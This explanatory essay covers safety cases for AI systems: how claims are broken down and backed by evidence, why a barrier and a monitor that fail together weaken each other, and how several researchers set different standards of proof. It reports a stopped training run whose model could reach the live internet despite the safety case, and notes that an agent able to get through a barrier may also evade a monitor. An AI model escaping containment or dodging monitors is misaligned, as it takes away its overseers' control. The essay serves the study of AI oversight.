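A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include proofs, tests and expert judgement, so developers can write a safety case for a system that nobody knows how to verify. The main claim is true if the smaller claims are true and the argument is valid, but a safety case doesn't guarantee either condition. A short program can check a formal proof, but it can't check expert judgement.

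OpenAI's safety case for the training run it stopped in September 2026 claimed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which was false. Its other claim was that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, but establishing a limit on how long an agent could stay online also requires evidence that something will stop the agent in time.

Safety cases often combine several imperfect defences. If a barrier and a monitor each fail once in a thousand attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same attempt about once in a million. Without independence, both could fail together as often as once in a thousand. Independence is hard to show for AI systems, because an agent clever enough to get through the barrier may also be better at avoiding the monitor.

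OpenAI treated its case as sufficient to start training. Agarwal would require anyone making a safety claim to state which inputs it covers, what it leaves out, and whether it gives up soundness, completeness or tractability. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to present a safety case, but with a quantitative guarantee, which they expect to require an explicit world model for the most capable systems. Tegmark and Omohundro set the strictest standard, since they consider evidence from tests necessary but accept only a mathematical proof as sufficient.
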